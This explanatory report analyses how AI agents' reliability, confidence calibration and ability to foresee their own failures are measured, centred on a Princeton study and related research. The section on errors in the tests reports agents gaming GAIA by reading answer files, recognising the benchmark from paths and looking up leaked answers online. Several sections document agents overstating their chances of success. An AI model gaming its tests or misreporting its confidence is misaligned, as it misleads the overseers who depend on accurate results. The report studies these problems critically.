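With Agent B, the airline can set the threshold anywhere between 30% and 95%. It then automates 70 of the 100 requests with no errors, and the employee sees only the 30 that need attention. With Agent A, no threshold separates the right answers from the wrong ones. A threshold of 70% or below lets everything through with a 30% error rate, and a higher one lets nothing through. The airline could check half of Agent A's answers at random, but the error rate among the rest would still be about 30%.

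With Agent C, the airline has to choose between automating more requests and making fewer errors. If it automates only the requests with 90% confidence, it automates 40% of the work with a 10% error rate. Lowering the threshold to 70% raises the automated share to 80% and the error rate to 20%. Researchers draw this trade-off as an accuracy-coverage curve, which plots accuracy among the automated tasks against their share of all tasks. The curve can be more useful than AUROC, which averages over all pairs of successes and failures. If a company will automate only its safest tenth of requests, it needs the confidence scores to identify those requests reliably, but it doesn't matter how they rank the rest.

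How much calibration matters depends on how the airline chooses the threshold. If its staff have time to check 30 requests in every hundred, they can take the 30 with the lowest confidence, and only the ranking of requests by confidence matters. If the airline wants to set the threshold by cost, the agent's confidence has to match how often it is right. Suppose a check costs $5, a wrong refund costs $25, and the employee always gets the answer right. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 20%, so the airline should automate requests when the agent's confidence is above 80%. If the agent is overconfident, that rule would let through more errors than the airline intended.

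Rabanser and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent that looks for bugs in proposed changes. The team automatically blocks a change when the agent is more than 85% confident that it contains a bug. But when the agent reports 90% confidence, it is right only 55% of the time, so the rule blocks dozens of sound changes.

Poor calibration is the easier fault to repair. With enough past results, testers can fit a curve that converts stated confidence into observed success rates. As long as the curve always rises, the order of the forecasts stays the same, and so does AUROC. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) rescaled one model's forecasts about coding tasks and reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. AUROC stayed at 0.58, not much better than guessing, so the corrected forecasts would have been accurate on average but of little help in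 choosing which tasks to check.

### What an agent scores by always stating its base rate

Agent A's 0.79 looks respectable for an agent whose confidence never changes. Any agent can get a score like it by working out its overall success rate, a, and stating that every time. A share a of its runs succeed and contribute (1 − a)² each, and the remaining 1 − a fail and contribute a² each:

$$\text{Brier} = a(1-a)^2 + (1-a)a^2 = a(1-a)$$

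One minus the Brier score is therefore 1 − a(1 − a).

| Success rate a | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for always stating a | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

If accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, this score rises by 0.12 even though the agent is no better at predicting which tasks it will fail. Agent C, whose confidence is useful, scores no higher than an agent with 80% accuracy that reports 80% confidence on every task. This affects the Princeton results because Rabanser and colleagues use one minus the Brier score alone as their overall predictability score. They also publish calibration and AUROC separately, and AUROC is the one that measures whether an agent can pick out its failures.

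The formula is symmetrical, so very weak agents also benefit. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time and always states 10% confidence scores 0.91. Kadavath and colleagues saw this on a set of programming problems, where their smallest models had good Brier scores because almost every program they wrote was wrong, which made failure easy to predict.

Learning the base rate still helps an overconfident agent. If Agent A had stated 95% every time, it would have scored 0.73 instead of 0.79. But this improves only calibration, and Hathidara attributes much of the drop in calibration error after confidence training to learning the base rate.

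The Brier skill score gives a fairer comparison. It divides the agent's Brier score by a(1 − a) and subtracts the result from 1, so a constant forecast at the base rate scores 0 whatever the accuracy. Agent A scores 0, Agent C 0.23 and Agent B 0.86. The measure becomes unstable when accuracy is close to 100%, because it then depends on a few failures.

### From single answers to whole tasks

Much of the research on agents' forecasts builds on a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, who asked whether language models could judge their own answers. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). They had models estimate two probabilities. P(True) is the probability that a proposed answer is correct. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes an answer.

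When a model was trained to predict P(IK), the target for each question was the fraction of 30 sampled answers that were right, so 20 right answers gave a target of two thirds. This is the same observed success rate, p̂, that testers use to measure outcome consistency, but calculated from single answers instead of runs.

A predictor trained only on trivia questions reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia. Its results on other subjects show how far ranking (AUROC) and overall score (Brier) can diverge. On arithmetic it had an AUROC of 0.928 and a Brier score of 0.194. On short Python programs its AUROC was much worse, at 0.687, but its Brier score was better, at 0.164. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training lowered the Brier score on arithmetic to 0.042, while AUROC could rise only slightly.

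P(IK) also changed with the information in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model estimated an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. The estimate rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. An agent's estimate could change in the same way during a run as it receives search results.

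Forecasting a whole task is harder than forecasting an answer, because success also depends on actions the agent has not yet taken and on how tools and customers will respond. Kaddour and colleagues extended P(IK) to P(IS), for "I succeed": the probability that an agent built on a given model will complete a task, given the information available so far. They collected estimates at three stages of coding work. Before the run, the forecaster could read the task and the code but could not change or execute anything. During the run, it saw the steps taken up to a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Afterwards, it saw the finished change to the code. The forecaster was a separate agent using the same model, so this is self-assessment only at the level of the model.

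A forecast's usefulness depends on when it is made. An early warning can prevent a wasted run, a warning partway through can stop the run, and one at the end can only keep a bad result from going out. Hathidara had the agent attach a confidence to every action, to allow a decision at any step. The confidence refers to the run's eventual outcome, not the correctness of the current step, because a long task usually has many acceptable routes and it is often unclear whether a single step was right.

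### Hard tasks, bad attempts and long runs

A model might predict its failures well just by recognizing questions that are hard for models in general. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of the same size and design that were trained on different text. On trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly, each model's P(IK) was about six percentage points higher for the questions it got right than for those the other model got right. P(IK) therefore captured a small amount of information specific to each model.

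Hathidara points out that an agent's confidence at a step can be higher in successful runs because the task is easy, because the attempt is going well, or because of how close the step is to the end of the run. A pooled AUROC, which compares every step of every successful run with every step of every failed one, doesn't separate these three causes.

Differences in task difficulty can raise AUROC even when an agent cannot distinguish its good attempts at a task from its bad ones. Suppose an agent attempts a simple refund and a complicated one ten times each. It succeeds nine times on the simple refund, stating 90% confidence in every run, and three times on the complicated one, stating 30% in every run. The pooled AUROC is 0.81, because most pairs compare a success on the simple refund with a failure on the complicated one. If testers compare only runs of the same task, every pair is a tie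 and the AUROC is 0.5.

Run length can mislead in a similar way. In Hathidara's tests on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, about 20% of runs succeeded but only about 6% of steps belonged to successful runs, so the failed runs were several times longer. Later steps were therefore more likely to come from failed runs. A formula that ignored the agent and gave each step a lower score than the one before reached a pooled AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the agent's stated confidence. Over the first three steps alone, the formula did no better than chance.

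Hathidara therefore calculates AUROC in several ways. The between-task version replaces each confidence with the average for its task, so only differences in difficulty between tasks affect the score. The within-task version compares successful and failed attempts at the same task. A stricter version compares them only at the same step number, which also removes the effect of length. This isolates attempt-level foresight, the ability to recognize that a particular attempt is going wrong. Measuring it requires a lot of data, because only tasks with both successes and failures can be used. Of the 128 tasks Hathidara used to test the untrained agent, only 20 qualified for the within-task comparison over the first three steps.

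The right remedy depends on why the agent is failing. If the task is too hard for it, another attempt will probably fail too, so the request should go to a person. If the agent can usually do the task but this attempt has gone wrong, restarting may be enough.

The steady and erratic agents from the beginning show the two extremes. Knowing the kind of request is enough to predict the steady agent's result. The erratic agent's result doesn't depend on the kind of request, so no forecast made from the request before the agent starts can beat a constant 60%, which scores 0.76.

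Consistency limits early forecasts in general. If a forecaster knows each task's true success probability p and nothing else, its expected Brier score is the average of p(1 − p). Outcome consistency, calculated from the same true probabilities, is 1 minus four times that average. If C is outcome consistency, the best possible score before the run is

$$1 - \frac{1 - C}{4}.$$

C and the limit are both 1 for the steady agent, while the erratic agent has a C of 0.04 and a limit of 0.76. Beating this limit requires information about the particular attempt, which is usually available only once the run is under way.

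### Forecasts from the agent's record

An observer may be able to predict an agent's results even when the agent's own confidence reports are poor. Suppose the steady agent states 95% confidence on every request, including the ones it always fails. Its ECE is 0.35, its AUROC is 0.5, and one minus its Brier score is 0.64, all of which are poor. Yet an airline employee with a table of the agent's past results can predict every outcome.

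The Princeton definition of predictability covers only the agent's own reports, which makes it narrower than the engineering practice from which Rabanser and colleagues derive it. They cite nuclear power, where engineers rather than the plant itself list the ways it can fail and estimate the probability of each. They defend self-reports as the only method available to people who use leading models through standard interfaces, which hide the models' internal probabilities. But a record of past successes and failures doesn't require access to the model's internals either. Rabanser and colleagues list as an open question whether users would be better at judging an agent if they saw success rates from testing instead of its stated confidence.

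They also object that a predictor trained on past results needs labelled data and works for only one model. It does need labelled data, but *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) casts doubt on the claim that it works for only one model. The paper describes a language model trained to predict the correctness of many different models, which predicted other models' correctness at least as well as its own. It outperformed both models trained to predict only their own correctness and the stated confidence of much larger models. This suggests that much of the information needed to predict failure is in the question and the record, which are as available to an outside predictor as to the model itself. The result is only indirect evidence about long agent runs, in which a tool may fail halfway through.

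An agent's record is of little use for predicting how it will handle a kind of request the airline has never received, and the record goes out of date as conditions change. Even a long and current record cannot show which of the erratic agent's refunds to check. For that, the airline would need evidence from the run itself, such as the agent's confidence, its tool calls or a second model's assessment of the trajectory.

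## Whether consistency and predictability are the main gaps

In a blog post about an early version of their study, which covered 14 models, Rabanser and colleagues call consistency and predictability the biggest gaps. They published the final version in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, after adding newer models and correcting the consistency formula. They argue that reliability is separate from accuracy and is improving more slowly, and that within reliability, consistency and the ability to tell successes from failures have improved least. They conclude that developers should work on these directly and not wait for more capable models to fix them. The published data support some parts of this argument much better than others.

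### What the Princeton study tested

Rabanser and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, four from Google and five from Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted 165 GAIA questions and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that other researchers had verified. The group used one scaffold for each benchmark, and the GAIA scaffold lets the model browse the web, run code and edit files.

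To measure consistency, the group ran every task five times. To measure robustness, they changed one condition at a time and divided the new accuracy by the old, capping the ratio at 1. GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five ways, imitating the typos, abbreviations and fragments of real users. In other tests, the group simulated faults in a fifth of tool calls or changed the format of the data, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". The agents rated their confidence after finishing, and GPT-4o judged whether they had broken any rules.

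Overall reliability is the unweighted average of the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would still get a high score.

The table shows scores for five of the agents, averaged over the two benchmarks. The figures come from Princeton University's tracker. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google and *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 give separate results for each benchmark. Calibration is 1 minus the expected calibration error, so higher is better.

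| | Accuracy | Consistency | Outcome consistency | Calibration | AUROC | One minus Brier | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.0% | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.2% | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
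| GPT-5.5 | 71.1% | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Range of all 15 | 17–80% | 0.69–0.84 | 0.55–0.87 | 0.36–0.93 | 0.54–0.75 | 0.43–0.84 | 0.84–0.99 | 0.69–0.87 |

The columns use different scales, so the fact that robustness has the highest scores doesn't confirm the claim. A robustness of 0.85 means that an agent loses 15% of its accuracy when conditions change. An AUROC of 0.54 is barely better than guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.62 for one minus the Brier score is worse than the 0.75 that any agent can get by stating 50% confidence every time. Finding the largest gap requires comparing each score with what an agent with no skill on that measure would get.

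### Reliability and accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics so that better accuracy would not automatically raise them. Two of the 15 agents succeed on about 50% of runs, but one has an outcome consistency of 0.55 and the other 0.67.

Across all 15 agents, however, overall reliability rises closely with accuracy, with a correlation of 0.92 calculated from the tracker's figures. This is mainly because of predictability, which has a correlation of 0.93 with accuracy, compared with 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness. The group scores predictability with the Brier score alone, which rewards high accuracy. AUROC, which doesn't, has a correlation of only 0.53 with accuracy.

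A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a site for public reviews of research papers, asked for an analysis of this kind. The reviewer suspected that some of the twelve metrics are correlated, in which case the overall score counts the same strength twice. They also objected to weighting everything equally, since a bank would care far more about harmful errors than about steady computing costs.

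Outcome consistency needs an adjustment for accuracy too, because very accurate agents have less room to be inconsistent. One way to make it is to split the variation in an agent's results into two parts. Some of it arises because the agent finds some tasks harder than others, and the rest because repeated runs of one task end differently. If C is outcome consistency and a is accuracy, the share due to repeated runs is

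$$\frac{1 - C}{4a(1-a)}.$$

For the steady agent from the beginning this share is 0%, and for the erratic agent it is 100% over many runs. (With only five runs per task the formula gives about four fifths of the true share, which affects all the agents equally.)

According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, outcome consistency rose from 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.84 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while accuracy rose from 46.7% to 79.2%. The share of variation due to repeated runs, calculated from the page's figures, fell only slightly, from 27% to 24% for the Flash models and from 27% to 23% for the Pro models. Google's newer agents are more consistent mainly because they are more accurate.

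GPT-5.5, by contrast, has an accuracy of 62.8% on GAIA but an outcome consistency of only 0.60, and repeated runs account for 43% of the variation. They account for 19% for the agent with the highest overall reliability, whose accuracy is only six points higher. This is good evidence that consistency is separate from accuracy, and that a buyer who looks only at accuracy would miss a large difference between agents. The case for treating predictability, as the group scores it, as a separate property is weak.

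### How far reliability lags

Rabanser and colleagues report that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors. Because the three companies' models have similar scores, the researchers consider the problem industry-wide. They suggest that consistent behaviour may be easier on τ-bench, which has fixed tools and a narrow range of actions, than on the open web.

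The overall score makes progress look slower than it is, because even a poor agent scores high. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on every run of every task and always states 50% confidence. Its outcome consistency over five runs would average 0.2, and its predictability would be 0.75. If it were typical of the 15 agents in every other respect, its overall reliability would be about 0.75, higher than that of four of them. Going from this agent to a perfect one would therefore raise the overall score by only about 0.25.

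Robustness has a similar effect. The agent with the lowest accuracy, 16.7%, already scores 0.92 for robustness, so a third of the overall score had very little room to rise.

In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly in absolute terms just because it lags behind accuracy. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years. They don't expect it to, because they think each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before. Going from 99% to 99.9% would take about as much work as going from 90% to 99%.

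On that view, a fairer comparison is how much of the remaining shortfall each generation removes. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the failure rate fell from 47% to 20%, or by 58%. The reliability shortfall, meaning the distance between overall reliability and a perfect 1, fell from 0.27 to 0.15, or by 44%. Between the two Pro models, the failure rate fell by 45% and the reliability shortfall by 20%. Reliability still lags on this measure, but by much less than comparing a 27-percentage-point drop in failures with a 0.12 gain in reliability would suggest. Two pairs of models from one company can't establish the size of the lag across the industry.

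### Time horizons and constant failure rates

Task length offers another way to compare what an agent can sometimes do with what it can do dependably. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time (its 50% time horizon) and four times out of five (its 80% horizon). It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, using a set of tasks that it has since replaced.

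The simplest model of failure assumes that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal error in every minute's worth of work. This is the same assumption as a fixed 98% chance of getting each step right. If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is then

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

If an agent fails at a constant rate during a task, doubling the task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of its five-hour tasks should complete a quarter of its ten-hour ones. Under this model, the 80% horizon, which is the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's estimate is 27 minutes, only 9% of the 50% horizon. The model predicts 94% success on tasks of that length, compared with 80% in METR's estimate.

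Claude Opus 4.5 therefore failed more often on short tasks than its 50% horizon would suggest. This means a company can't work out what it can safely delegate by taking a model's 50% horizon and assuming a constant failure rate. The estimate would be too optimistic, even though it gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of only about 25 seconds at 99.9% success, the kind of standard Rabanser and colleagues have in mind for high-stakes work.

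Agents with quite different faults can produce the same gap between 27 and 93 minutes, so the gap alone does not measure inconsistency. Suppose that 16% of tasks are beyond an agent, whatever their length, and that it has a constant failure rate on the rest. Its 80% horizon would also be about 9% of its 50% horizon. It would fail every attempt at the impossible tasks, which is consistent behaviour. A time horizon depends only on the average success rate at each length, so even an agent whose runs never differed could have a short 80% horizon.

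The risk of failure might also change over the course of a task. An agent may be most likely to fail at the start, by misreading the task, and fairly safe once it has understood it, which would lower the ratio below 32%. If errors made later errors more likely, as in the drift that Lee described on Toolathlon, the risk would grow and raise the ratio above 32%. The low ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 gives no sign that compounding errors dominate, but a mixture of easy and impossible tasks could be hiding them. Human working time is also an imperfect measure of how many chances an agent has to go wrong. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to run the same tasks repeatedly and record when each failed run went wrong.

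A single ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons also doesn't show that reliability is improving more slowly than capability. The 80% horizon would have to grow more slowly than the 50% horizon over successive models.

### Consistency after the correction

The blog post gives outcome consistency scores between 30% and 75%, while the corrected scores in the final version lie between 55% and 87%. The change of formula doesn't explain the whole difference, because the two sets cover different models and Princeton also repaired its GAIA scaffold in between. But the group was using the old, much stricter formula when it judged consistency to be one of the biggest gaps.

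The final paper still describes outcome consistency as low across all models. That seems too harsh for the four agents with the highest overall reliability, which score between 0.81 and 0.87. After correcting for the bias from using five runs, two attempts by one of these agents at the same task end the same way about nine times in ten, compared with about three in four for GPT-5.5 on GAIA. Whether nine in ten is good enough depends on the job. When two attempts end differently, one of them has failed, so an airline that let such an agent issue refunds would still treat many customers with identical cases differently.

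Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents repeat the same mix of actions more reliably than the same order. Distributional consistency (for the mix) is between 0.77 and 0.90, and sequential consistency (for the order) is between 0.58 and 0.78. The researchers see this as a weakness in planning. Part of the difference comes from how the two are measured, since a change in order lowers only sequential consistency, while a change in the mix lowers both.

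Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. The group attributes this to larger models knowing more ways to approach a task, which gives them more ways to vary. Reasoning models did better than models without extended reasoning on most dimensions, but not on τ-bench consistency. As GAIA questions got harder, some agents became more consistent, probably because they failed every time, while others became less consistent. Most agents' costs varied more on the hard questions, and Gemini and Claude models took many more actions on them.

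### Calibration, discrimination and a constant forecast

The blog post calls predictability the weakest dimension. In the final version, Rabanser and colleagues separate predictability's two parts and conclude that calibration has improved noticeably while discrimination has not. AUROC, which measures discrimination, has generally risen in recent models on τ-bench but has stagnated on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones.

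Calibration can improve without any change in how an agent judges its own work. If an agent always states 100% confidence, its calibration score and one minus its Brier score both equal its accuracy. If its accuracy rose from 0.5 to 0.8, both measures would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 too.

Gemini 3.5 Flash closely resembles this agent. With an accuracy of 80.0%, it would score 0.80 for calibration, 0.50 for AUROC and 0.80 for one minus the Brier score if it always reported complete certainty. Its actual scores are 0.80, 0.54 and 0.81. The rise in calibration from 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.80 is therefore no evidence that the newer model's confidence separates its successes from its failures any better.

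Other agents have made real progress. GPT-5.5 has a calibration score of 0.89 and an accuracy of 71.1%, while the top-ranked agent has 0.93 and 74.6%. Rabanser and colleagues single out Anthropic's models for good calibration, although Claude Opus 4.7 is, unusually, consistently underconfident on GAIA.

A constant forecast at the agent's average success rate is a tougher standard than constant certainty. The agents ranked second to fourth for overall reliability score 0.80 or 0.81 for predictability, but would have scored roughly 0.83 to 0.84 by stating their average success rates every time. An airline would therefore have made better forecasts from these agents' test results than from their stated confidence. Only two of the 15 agents clearly beat the constant forecast, the top-ranked agent by about 0.03 and GPT-5.5 by about 0.02.

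The comparison is slightly unfair to the agents, because nobody tells them their success rate in advance. Agents that score below the constant forecast can also still give useful confidence estimates. On GAIA, Gemini 3.1 Pro has an AUROC of 0.72, so it usually gives successes higher confidence than failures. It scores 0.78 against 0.82 for the constant forecast because its confidence estimates are too far from its real success rate. Recalibrating them on past results could well lift it above the constant forecast. Poor calibration is still a substantial part of the problem for this agent, and its developers could fix it with little effort.

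Recalibration can't fix Gemini 3.5 Flash's confidence scores because it doesn't change how they rank the answers. The model's AUROC on GAIA is 0.57, compared with 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The older model's confidence is therefore more useful for deciding which answers to check, even though that model is wrong much more often.

Gemini's AUROC may have dropped because its remaining failures are harder to recognise, not because it got worse at judging its own answers. An agent that fails half of GAIA will often fail in obvious ways, such as never finding a web page or being unable to open a file, and the confidence prompt asks whether it encountered errors. Once an agent solves those questions, its remaining failures may be subtle misreadings that look like successes to the agent. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing how well the old and new models rank the same set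 of answers. Under either explanation, users get less warning of the failures that remain.

The τ-bench scores are less reliable than the GAIA scores. An agent with 80% accuracy on 26 tasks fails the equivalent of about five of them, and AUROC depends on how confident it was on those few. The paper also describes these results inconsistently. Captions in its appendix state that confidence carries no information about correctness for most agents, with modest exceptions for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, while the main text describes improvement. The tracker's averages fit the main text much better, since they imply a τ-bench AUROC of about 0.72 for GPT-5.5.

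### Sensitivity to wording

Agents' sensitivity to rewording may matter as much as their inconsistency, but the high robustness scores obscure it because they average three tests. Most agents do almost perfectly when tools fail or data formats change, but rewording the instructions has a much larger effect. The top-ranked agent scores 0.94 for robustness overall but only 0.77 for rewording on GAIA, meaning its accuracy falls from 68.5% to about 53% when the same questions are written as a hurried user might write them.

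One of the paper's example tasks is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, according to the most recent census. A reworded version reads "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls". A person would treat these as the same question. The 15 agents' rewording scores on GAIA range from 0.66 to 1.00.

Rabanser and colleagues recognise this weakness and suggest that GAIA exposes it because a misread request on the open web can start an entirely different search, whereas on τ-bench it still leads to one of a few possible actions. They also warn that they tested only a small sample of the tool and data changes that happen in practice, so the near-perfect scores on those tests don't show that agents can cope with a major software update.

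Some of the loss may come from the rewriting. GAIA accepts only answers that almost exactly match the expected ones, so if GPT-4o blurred a formatting instruction, a correct answer could count as a failure. Even so, a 15-point fall in accuracy is too large to ignore, and it makes the claim that consistency and predictability are the two main gaps look incomplete. Real customers rarely send the same words twice. To the airline, sensitivity to wording and inconsistency between runs would look the same, because in both cases similar customers would get different answers.

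### Errors in the tests themselves

Faulty answer keys can account for a large part of an apparent predictability gap. On all 50 τ-bench airline tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 52.8% and a predictability of 0.56, according to Princeton University. On the 26 verified tasks, its accuracy was 71.8% and its predictability was 0.78, so removing the faulty tasks halved the gap between its predictability and a perfect score. Consistency rose only from 0.69 to 0.74, and robustness fell slightly. Faulty keys affect consistency less because an agent that gives the same correct answer five times still gets five identical results when the key is wrong.

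GAIA had different problems. The Princeton group found three ways for agents to get the answers without doing the work. Each task's directory included a file with the answer. File paths contained the benchmark's name, so agents could identify the test they were taking. Many agents went straight to websites that host copies of GAIA with its answers. The group removed the answers from the task files, disguised the paths and blocked the main sites.

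Shortcuts like these would raise accuracy and could distort consistency in either direction. An agent that always found the answer file would look perfectly consistent, while one that found a copy of GAIA on only some runs would look inconsistent. The scaffold also used to fail on every task with an Excel spreadsheet because a software component was missing, and such failures raise measured consistency for reasons unrelated to the model.

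The group acknowledges that two benchmarks can't represent all the work agents do. The PREreview reviewer points to medicine, law and finance, where failures take other forms. Testing at temperature zero may also make the agents look more consistent than they would be in use, because a developer seeking the highest accuracy might need a higher temperature and would then get more variation between runs.

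### Whether reliability needs targeted work

The most direct objection to the argument is that more capable models will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues reply that agents will stay far from perfect accuracy because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. This reply is less convincing for jobs than for benchmarks. An airline's refund policy doesn't get harder when a better model comes out, so an agent that failed a fifth of the requests last year may fail very few next year.

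Toloka, a company that sells data and testing for AI models, offers some evidence for the objection in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*. It claims that a new model version or a higher reasoning setting fixes the tasks that an agent fails only on some runs. Of the tasks that the agent fails on every run, 93% to 99% remain unsolved after an upgrade. If that were generally true, upgrades would largely fix inconsistency, and the lasting problem would be the tasks that agents always fail.

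The Princeton figures don't show this pattern. Between the Gemini generations, the share of variation due to differences between repeated runs stayed close to a quarter, so chance failures and fixed differences between tasks shrank at about the same rate. GPT-5.5's results on GAIA are further evidence that a capable new model can still be erratic. Toloka also benefits commercially if people believe agents need better data, so its figures need independent confirmation.

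A second objection is that variation can be useful even outside brainstorming tools. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to behave consistently might stop it from exploring and finding better strategies. In the blog post, they suggest that an agent could try different strategies during development but follow one settled plan once a company deploys it. That would suit processing refunds, where the company knows the task in advance, better than open-ended research.

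Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), addressed to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, bases its case for targeted optimization on uneven progress. It argues that calibration and safety have improved, probably because companies trained for them, while consistency and discrimination have not, which suggests that companies haven't yet tried to improve them. It concludes that targeted optimization is "both feasible and necessary", and that agents are unlikely to reach 99.9% reliability without it.

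This is the weakest part of the argument. Companies don't publish how they train their leading models, and the group acknowledges that it can't confirm its guess. Calibration scores also rise with accuracy, as Gemini 3.5 Flash shows, so higher accuracy can explain some of the improvement without special training. If discrimination has stagnated, that may be because it is hard to improve rather than because nobody has worked on it. The study only compares existing models, so it can't show that training would fix the weaknesses it identifies.

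The study also doesn't show how much better software around the model could help, because it kept that software, the scaffold, fixed. The PREreview reviewer notes that companies improve reliability mainly by adding retries, fallbacks and human checkpoints. *HAL*, an agent leaderboard run by the same Princeton University group, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did drastically better on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, when the group replaced its own scaffold with one built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. After correcting some grading errors by hand, the group declared the benchmark solved. That result concerns accuracy, and the group plans to test the reliability of agents built on Claude Code and OpenAI's equivalent, Codex.

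## Whether agents can tell that they are likely to fail

The Princeton group asked agents for their confidence only after a run had ended, too late to prevent a failure. Two studies of coding work tested whether agents can give an earlier warning by collecting forecasts from them at several points.

In a study published in February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects in which hidden tests check whether a change works. A typical task involves about 107 lines of code across four files. At each stage, a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The table shows the average estimate at each stage, followed by AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

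| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the run | 70% / 0.62 | 99% / 0.53 | 64% / 0.64 |
| A quarter of the way | 67% / 0.53 | 87% / 0.49 | 58% / 0.62 |
| Halfway | 63% / 0.51 | 80% / 0.64 | 37% / 0.52 |
| Three quarters | 47% / 0.53 | 67% / 0.64 | 17% / 0.52 |
| After the run | 73% / 0.58 | 77% / 0.51 | 61% / 0.55 |
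| After, told to find bugs | 61% / 0.55 | 62% / 0.57 | 47% / 0.64 |

All but one of these averages are above the actual success rate, most of them by a wide margin.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, December 2025), the older of the two studies, reports three experiments in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each predicted their own performance.

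### Before the run

Barkan and colleagues began with 1,140 short Python problems from BigCodeBench. They asked each model how likely it was to solve a problem in a single attempt, and separately had it try. They switched off extended reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the problem in hidden working before giving its forecast. The prompt warned that a failure after a confident forecast would be "a very costly mistake". Every model still overestimated its success rate, although most ranked the problems better than chance. Overconfidence fell steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, but there was no such trend among the GPT and Llama models.

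When Kaddour and colleagues asked for forecasts at this stage, Gemini's averaged 99%, so they could vary little between tasks. The GPT and Claude forecasts were lower and ranked the tasks a little better.

For all three models, these early forecasts had a slightly higher AUROC than an ordinary review of the finished code, even though the reviewer had more information. The evidence for a real difference is weak. For GPT, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the run and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and the intervals for Claude overlap just as much. Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that the difference is in the same direction for all three models. But if there were no real difference, three independent results would all favor the early forecasts about one time in eight by chance, and these results aren't even independent, because they come from the same 100 tasks.

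Their explanation is that a plausible piece of code distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. One task was to add a new dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. The forecast before the run was a 45% chance of success, with the main risk being not knowing the exact setting that Chromium, the underlying browser engine, requires. The reviewer of the finished code found the logic sound and put the chance at 82%, but the code failed. The example fits the explanation, but a single case can't show how often this happens.

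A second forecast from another company's model adds little at this stage. The three models' early forecasts fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. All three models usually predicted success, so their agreement was not evidence that a task was easy.

### Decisions when failure costs money

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested how models use their forecasts. They offered each model a series of nine programming contracts. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. Before each decision, the model stated its chance of success, and it could see the results of the contracts it had accepted so far.

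The researchers built the contracts from 271 problems that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. Each model faced all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable contracts, once each. Exactly half of the contracts were therefore solvable, and earlier contracts didn't help predict the next one, except by showing that about half would fail. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract.

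No model fully learned that lesson, and every model's average forecast was still above 50% at the ninth contract. But some models changed their behaviour much more than others. GPT-4.1 accepted contracts at almost the same rate throughout and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved a great deal.

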